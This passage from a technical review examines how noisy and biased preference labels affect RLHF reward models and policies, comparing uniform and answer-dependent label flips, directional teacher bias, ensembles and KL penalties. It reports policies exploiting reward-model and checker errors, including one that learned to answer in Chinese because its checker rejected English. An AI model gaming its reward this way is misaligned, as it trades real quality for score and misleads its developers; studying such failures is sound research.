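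The guarantee fails if the flip rate depends on the answers. In the previous section's example, the overall flip rate is 25%, but on pairs with a confident wrong answer only 44% of labels favour the better answer, instead of 80%. Correcting for a flip rate of 25% turns the 44% into (0.44 − 0.25)/0.5, or 38%, which is even further from 80%. This happens because the formula enlarges any majority, on the assumption that noise has shrunk it, and here a small majority of labels favours the worse answer.

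A developer also has to estimate the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and checking the results on held-out labels, but if the same annotators made those labels, the check will favour a model that shares their mistakes.

### Flips that depend on the answers

Some non-uniform flips are harmless. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) makes flips more likely between answers of similar quality, as Gao and colleagues' stochastic noise does, and reports that its methods still perform well. Such flips make the order of close pairs harder to detect but don't reverse it. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that a tendency towards one label value has the same effect as uniform flips. Crowd workers' preference for the page on the left is an example, if the better page is equally likely to be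 on either side.

Xu and colleagues tested a more damaging kind. They gave each pair a flip probability based on features such as the lengths of the two answers, and reversed the labels with the highest probabilities, so similar pairs tended to flip together. They then trained a small language model, Pythia-1B, on two datasets. In HH_Golden the chosen answer is usually much better than the rejected one, and in UltraFeedback the gap is smaller. The table shows how often the trained policy ordered uncorrupted test pairs correctly:

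| Dataset | Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Xu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH_Golden | 0% | 98.9% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| HH_Golden | 20% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

On HH_Golden, ordinary DPO's accuracy stayed close to the share of uncorrupted labels (80% and 60%). The policy had probably learned which kinds of pairs to get wrong. Robust DPO helped when 20% of labels were corrupted but did worse than ordinary DPO at 40% on both datasets, which would be expected if it strengthened the patterns it was supposed to remove. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, was less affected. With 40% of labels corrupted, ordinary DPO on this model still ordered 65% of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly.

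Xu and colleagues' own method learns a separate flip probability for each pair and lost hardly any accuracy. But it estimated those probabilities from the answers' lengths, which were among the features that had determined the flips. A developer with real labels would have to guess which features mislead annotators.

Random flips are still a common way to imitate human annotators. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses them to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random flips imitate carelessness reasonably well, but not a taste that many annotators share.

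### A teacher biased in one direction

Xu and colleagues flipped labels according to what the two answers looked like, regardless of which was better, so the flips were not designed to favour one kind of answer. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated a bias that does favour one kind. The true reward in their simulation is a weighted sum of 20 features. A teacher labels 5,000 pairs using weights shifted in a fixed direction, so it overrates the same mixture of features every time. The learner also has 50 labels from simulated people, who make only random errors.

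When the shift was small, the 5,000 teacher labels were more useful than the 50 human ones. ABC-Align adjusts the balance between the two sources during training. As the shift grew, it gave the human labels more weight, and its accuracy fell gradually.

More teacher labels would not have removed the bias. Suppose the shift is as large as the true weights and at right angles to them, and the answers' features are spread evenly in all directions. A model that copied the teacher perfectly would then put a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order, whether it had 5,000 teacher labels or five million. Similarly, in Frankel and colleagues' formula for the error in each training step, the number of teacher labels appears in the term for random error but not in the term for bias, which shrinks only when the human labels get more weight.

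They also tried real teachers, using smaller reward models to label most of a dataset while keeping human labels for 5% of it:

| Teacher | Agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

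Pooling the labels helped with the two better teachers and hurt with the others. ABC-Align was the most accurate throughout, but in the last row it gained five points from the labels of an untrained teacher that agrees with people half the time. Those labels should contain almost no useful information, so some of the gain in the other rows may also come from something else, such as steadier training.

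### How optimisation selects the reward model's mistakes

Most of these tests measure how well a model orders pairs that someone else chose. A policy in training instead searches for high scores, and an answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A harder search finds more of both kinds of answer.

The simplest search is to write several answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose there are 16 answers, and their true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The scores, which are the sum of the two, then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is on average 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.5, above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to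 the scores, so on average half of that 2.5 comes from quality and half from error. The chosen answer is therefore on average 1.25 better than the mean, whereas scoring without errors would give one 1.77 better.

So random error wastes part of the search but doesn't turn it into a loss. Directional error can. Suppose instead that 10% of a policy's answers are confident but wrong. They are worth 1 point less than the others, which are all equally good, but the reward model scores them 1 point higher. The search picks one whenever it is available:

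| Answers to choose from | Random error: winner's score | Random error: true quality | Directional error: winner's score | Directional error: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

An evaluation of this policy would correspond to the first row and would overrate the policy by 0.2 on average, which might not change its rank. With 16 answers to choose from, the same mistakes determine which one is chosen 81% of the time. The problem can't be detected from the rising score, because the score also rises when the error is random and the answers are improving.

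Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues studied it with 25% of the preference labels flipped, and found that combining several reward models reduced it. Flipping labels at random makes a reward model less accurate, but it doesn't make the model overrate a particular kind of answer that the policy could learn to produce.

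More recent experiments use more realistic errors. Pan and colleagues reversed labels at rates that depended on the content, trained reward models on the labels, and used the reward models to train policies. Their filtering method reduced the reward model's squared error by 36% on a safety dataset. The policies improved less. One policy's safety score on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745, and another's from 0.953 to 0.965. The largest gain on any of the three safety tests was from 0.217 to 0.268. Pan and colleagues did not report a policy trained on uncorrupted labels, so the results don't show how much the reversed labels had reduced safety.

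*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a related kind of training, in which a program or a judge model marks answers right or wrong. Judges that were right at most 81% of the time left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, which flipped labels at random, a policy still improved when only 55% of the labels were right. The tasks and training methods differ, but a likely reason is that a judge repeats its mistakes, so a policy can learn to give the answers it wrongly marks as right, whereas random flips have no pattern to learn.

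The same review also has evidence that consistent errors aren't always dangerous. Faulty tests for programming tasks inflated the training reward by accepting some wrong programs, but accuracy on new problems did not change, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 training steps. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that systematic errors act much like noise when a policy can't exploit them for reward. When a policy can, it may do so in unexpected ways, as when one learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected English.

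### More data, several reward models and a limit on movement

Developers have three common defences against overoptimisation, and all of them work better against random error than against directional error.

More labels bring the reward model closer to whatever the labels express. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on the quality lost by choosing the answer that the reward model scores highest. If people's preferences are often nearly even, cutting the model's squared error to one eighth only halves the limit. If the best answer is nearly always a clear favourite, the limit falls to about one eighth. But the proof assumes that people choose according to the true reward, apart from random variation, so it doesn't cover a bias they share.

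An ensemble of reward models reduces the errors that the models don't share. In the example with 16 answers, averaging four models with independent errors raises the real gain from 1.25 to 1.58, close to the maximum of 1.77. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, averaging four gives only 1.39, and adding more cannot raise the gain above 1.44. Models trained on the same labels will share whatever bias those labels contain. Using the lowest of the models' scores is more cautious but has the same weakness, because it marks down only answers on which the models disagree.

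The third defence is the penalty that keeps the policy near its reference model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers biases that depend on the condition annotators are in when they work. In its example, such a bias moves the preference between two answers from 50% to 53%, and the paper warns that training can make the bias more visible. The formula for the best policy shows by how much. If the reference model writes two answers equally often, training raises the odds in the labels to the power 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.5, and Frankel and colleagues set it to 0.1 in their DPO experiment:

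| Labels that favour an answer | Its share after training, β = 0.5 | Its share after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (slight bias) | 56% | 77% |
| 56% (confident wrong answer) | 62% | 92% |
| 80% (real preference) | 94% | Nearly 100% |

A strong penalty is therefore useful against small biases. With β at 0.5, the policy keeps most of the benefit of a real 80% preference, and a 3-point bias grows only to 6 points. But no value of β makes the policy choose the better answer more often once most labels favour the confident wrong one.

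Changing the penalty doesn't repair the damage from random flips either. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty generally didn't help and sometimes made things worse. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried a weaker penalty on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, and the policy still fell well short of one trained on clean labels.

Another option is to filter out suspicious labels, but this depends on wrong labels looking unusual. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors follow patterns as regular as those of correct labels, and a bias shared by most annotators produces such errors.

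Comparing annotators with one another has a similar limit. *BA-DPO* (2026) estimates each annotator's bias towards some attribute, such as length, and proves that the labels determine these biases only up to a common offset. Suppose two answers differ only in length, and three annotators' labels favour the longer one by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the reward scale. Length may have no value, in which case those numbers are the annotators' biases, or it may be worth 0.5, in which case their biases are −0.3, 0 and 0.3. Both explanations predict the same labels, so choosing between them takes outside information, such as a requirement on how long the answers should be. A few trusted labels can also provide this information, as in Frankel and colleagues' simulation, but only if the people giving them don't have the same bias.
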